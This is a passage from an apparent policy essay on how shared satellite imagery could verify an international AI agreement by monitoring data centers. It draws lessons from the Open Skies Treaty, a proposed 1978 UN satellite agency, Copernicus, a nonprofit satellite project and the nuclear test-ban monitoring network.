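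Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observed country received a copy of the pictures, and any other member could buy one. A small country with no satellites could therefore see what the Americans had seen over Russia. Because officials from both sides were present when the cameras ran, neither side could easily claim that the other had faked the pictures. Members could use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, so they were a shared signal among governments but of no use to outside analysts.

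Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions, and their disputes were mostly about where planes could fly. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. Russia also refused flights close to its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty barred flights within 10 kilometers of a country that had not joined, and Russia, unlike nearly all other states, recognized the two regions as countries. In 2019 Russia refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise.

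The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. It cited Russian restrictions on flights and accused Moscow of using the treaty's images to help target American and European infrastructure. The accusation illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to share their images with the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

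Russia's request shows why the right to copies mattered. Most of the remaining members were American allies, so the United States might have kept seeing Russia through their copies while Russia lost its view of the United States. An agreement on AI would need a rule to prevent this, such as ending a country's access to copies when it leaves.

Rivals used the same images under the treaty for almost nineteen years without serious disputes over whether they were genuine, which suggests that rival states can trust shared images. The treaty gives less reason to expect such an arrangement to last, because each country controlled the airspace over its own sites and could close it to foreign planes at six months' notice, or sooner by breaking the rules. Satellites avoid this problem because they don't need permission to pass overhead.

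### The agency France proposed in 1978

French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency at a United Nations session on disarmament in May 1978. The agency would have helped verify arms control agreements and monitor crises, and it would have made satellite evidence available to countries that had none. A UN expert group concluded in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible. The group described an agency that would begin by interpreting images from countries that already had satellites, then build its own ground stations to receive them, and finally launch its own satellites.

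The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the useful satellites, and neither wanted to help. They already verified compliance with their treaties through national technical means. Sharing the pictures would have shown others how much their satellites could see, and both governments preferred to judge compliance themselves rather than leave it to an international staff. The Soviet Union had also long treated foreign observation as espionage. It reversed its position in 1988 and proposed a similar agency, but the United States still did not want one, and the UN never built it.

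The weakness of the 1978 plan was that the agency would at first have depended on images from the two countries it most needed to watch. That dependence is no longer necessary, because companies in several countries now sell sharper images than the public could have hoped for then. A group of middle-sized countries could set up the first stage without asking Washington or Beijing, though they would still need both governments to care about the results.

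### Who pays, who can switch it off and who interprets

Copernicus, the European program behind Sentinel-2, already supplies everyone with the same free images. European taxpayers fund it, and EU rules allow restrictions on the data for security reasons. Users interpret the images for themselves. In the *Post*'s check and the case of the fakes from Jammu and Adampur, the images helped test sharper pictures from other sources, which is probably their best use in an AI agreement too. They could show when construction took place, but they are too coarse for estimating a site's power.

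Beijing might not regard Europe as neutral, since most EU members are American allies. But an analyst in China can download the full Sentinel-2 archive before a dispute begins and would keep those copies if Europe later restricted access. Free government programs can also lose their funding. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next mission of Landsat, the American counterpart of Sentinel-2, and told NASA to study whether companies could take over.

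Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian organizations. Its cofounder Bill Greer, who used to work for Maxar (now Vantor), told CJR that he wants to avoid depending on money from any government. The group still has to raise the capital, find a home country outside American control, and design safeguards against abuse.

Those safeguards would also give someone the power to withhold images. That person or group would have to decide which customers are dangerous and which places are too sensitive to show during a war, much as Planet did. A nonprofit might make better decisions than a company that earns most of its revenue from defense and intelligence customers, but a rival government would still have to trust whoever made them. One satellite couldn't match Planet's daily coverage, but data centers change slowly enough that one sharp picture a month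 would be useful.

In a guide to satellite imagery, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that international organizations consider using satellite images as part of verification in future agreements, and cites the IAEA's imagery team as a precedent. The advice is sensible but leaves the practical questions to negotiators. The Federation also advises policymakers to use imagery for "competition analysis" and calls it particularly useful for watching less transparent countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether a shared system would be used for verification or for competition analysis.

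| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can switch it off | Who interprets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Skies | mostly the country making the flight | the country below, by refusing flights or leaving | each member |
| The 1978 agency | its members, had it existed | at first, the countries supplying images | the agency's staff |
| Copernicus | the EU and European governments | the EU | anyone who downloads the data |
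| Common Space | private funders, if it finds them | its managers or host country | journalists and aid groups |
| Imagery in an AI agreement | for negotiators to settle | depends on the suppliers | for negotiators to settle |

None of these would give the United States and China sharp images that neither could cut off. A shared archive might come closer. To build one, an independent office could buy images from American, European and Asian companies on a fixed schedule and immediately send the same copies to both governments and to universities in several countries. If a company later withdrew its images, as Planet apparently did with some of the Gulf, the recipients would already have copies.

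At the June 2026 price for new Pléiades Neo images, buying a 5-square-kilometer image of each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map every month would cost about $190,000 a year. Licenses to share the images and larger images for large sites would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of a single large data center, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. An American company could still refuse to photograph sites in Texas if the US government asked it to, so the office would need suppliers under several governments.

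The archive could also make later tampering easy to catch. When a satellite takes a picture, its operator could publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the entire file. Anyone who received the picture could compute the code again, and it would almost certainly differ if someone had changed even one pixel. A hash can't reveal a forgery made before the operator published the hash, so the office would need to look for those by comparing pictures of the same site from different companies.

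### The same picture, read differently

A more basic objection is that governments may interpret the same images differently, just as people who examined the silo images disagreed about China's motives.

The dispute over the S-400 battery at Adampur shows how people can defend a claim against contrary evidence by narrowing it. Pakistan's military said it had destroyed the battery. India then released a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi speaking at the base in front of intact launch tubes. Accounts supporting Pakistan replied that its forces had claimed only to have hit the radars. Pham notes that Pakistan had offered no independently verifiable evidence of that either.

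Even people with no stake in the result count damage differently. Before the *Post* published its figures, the *New York Times* had found strikes at 14 American military sites or air defense installations, and CNN had reported damage at 16 installations, both close to the *Post*'s 15 sites. But research cited by NBC News found 100 targets hit across 11 bases, while the *Post* counted 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment. Some of the gap reflects different dates and access to images, and some surely comes from what each group counted as a target.

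An agreement can work if both sides give the same answer to the few questions its rules depend on, even if they disagree about other things in the picture. Negotiators can choose questions that leave little room for argument, such as whether a declared building has a closed roof or how many cooling units stand beside it. The two independent counts of chillers at Colossus 2 differed by only two, which would rarely matter if the rule allowed a small margin. Governments would be far more likely to disagree about whether the site was "for military use".

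Governments could agree on the counting rules before a dispute arises. Technical teams from both countries could practice on sites each side has already disclosed, compare their counts with the true figures and write down how to treat awkward cases, such as a chiller that has arrived but isn't connected. A government could still lie about a violation, but other countries would recognize the lie more easily because the government would have to reject a method its own experts had helped write.

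Rivals already share evidence this way for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a network of seismic and other stations and sends the data to countries that have signed the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. Its staff publish technical bulletins on what the stations recorded, but under the treaty, member states make the final judgment about whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The three countries exchange the data even though the treaty has never entered into force.
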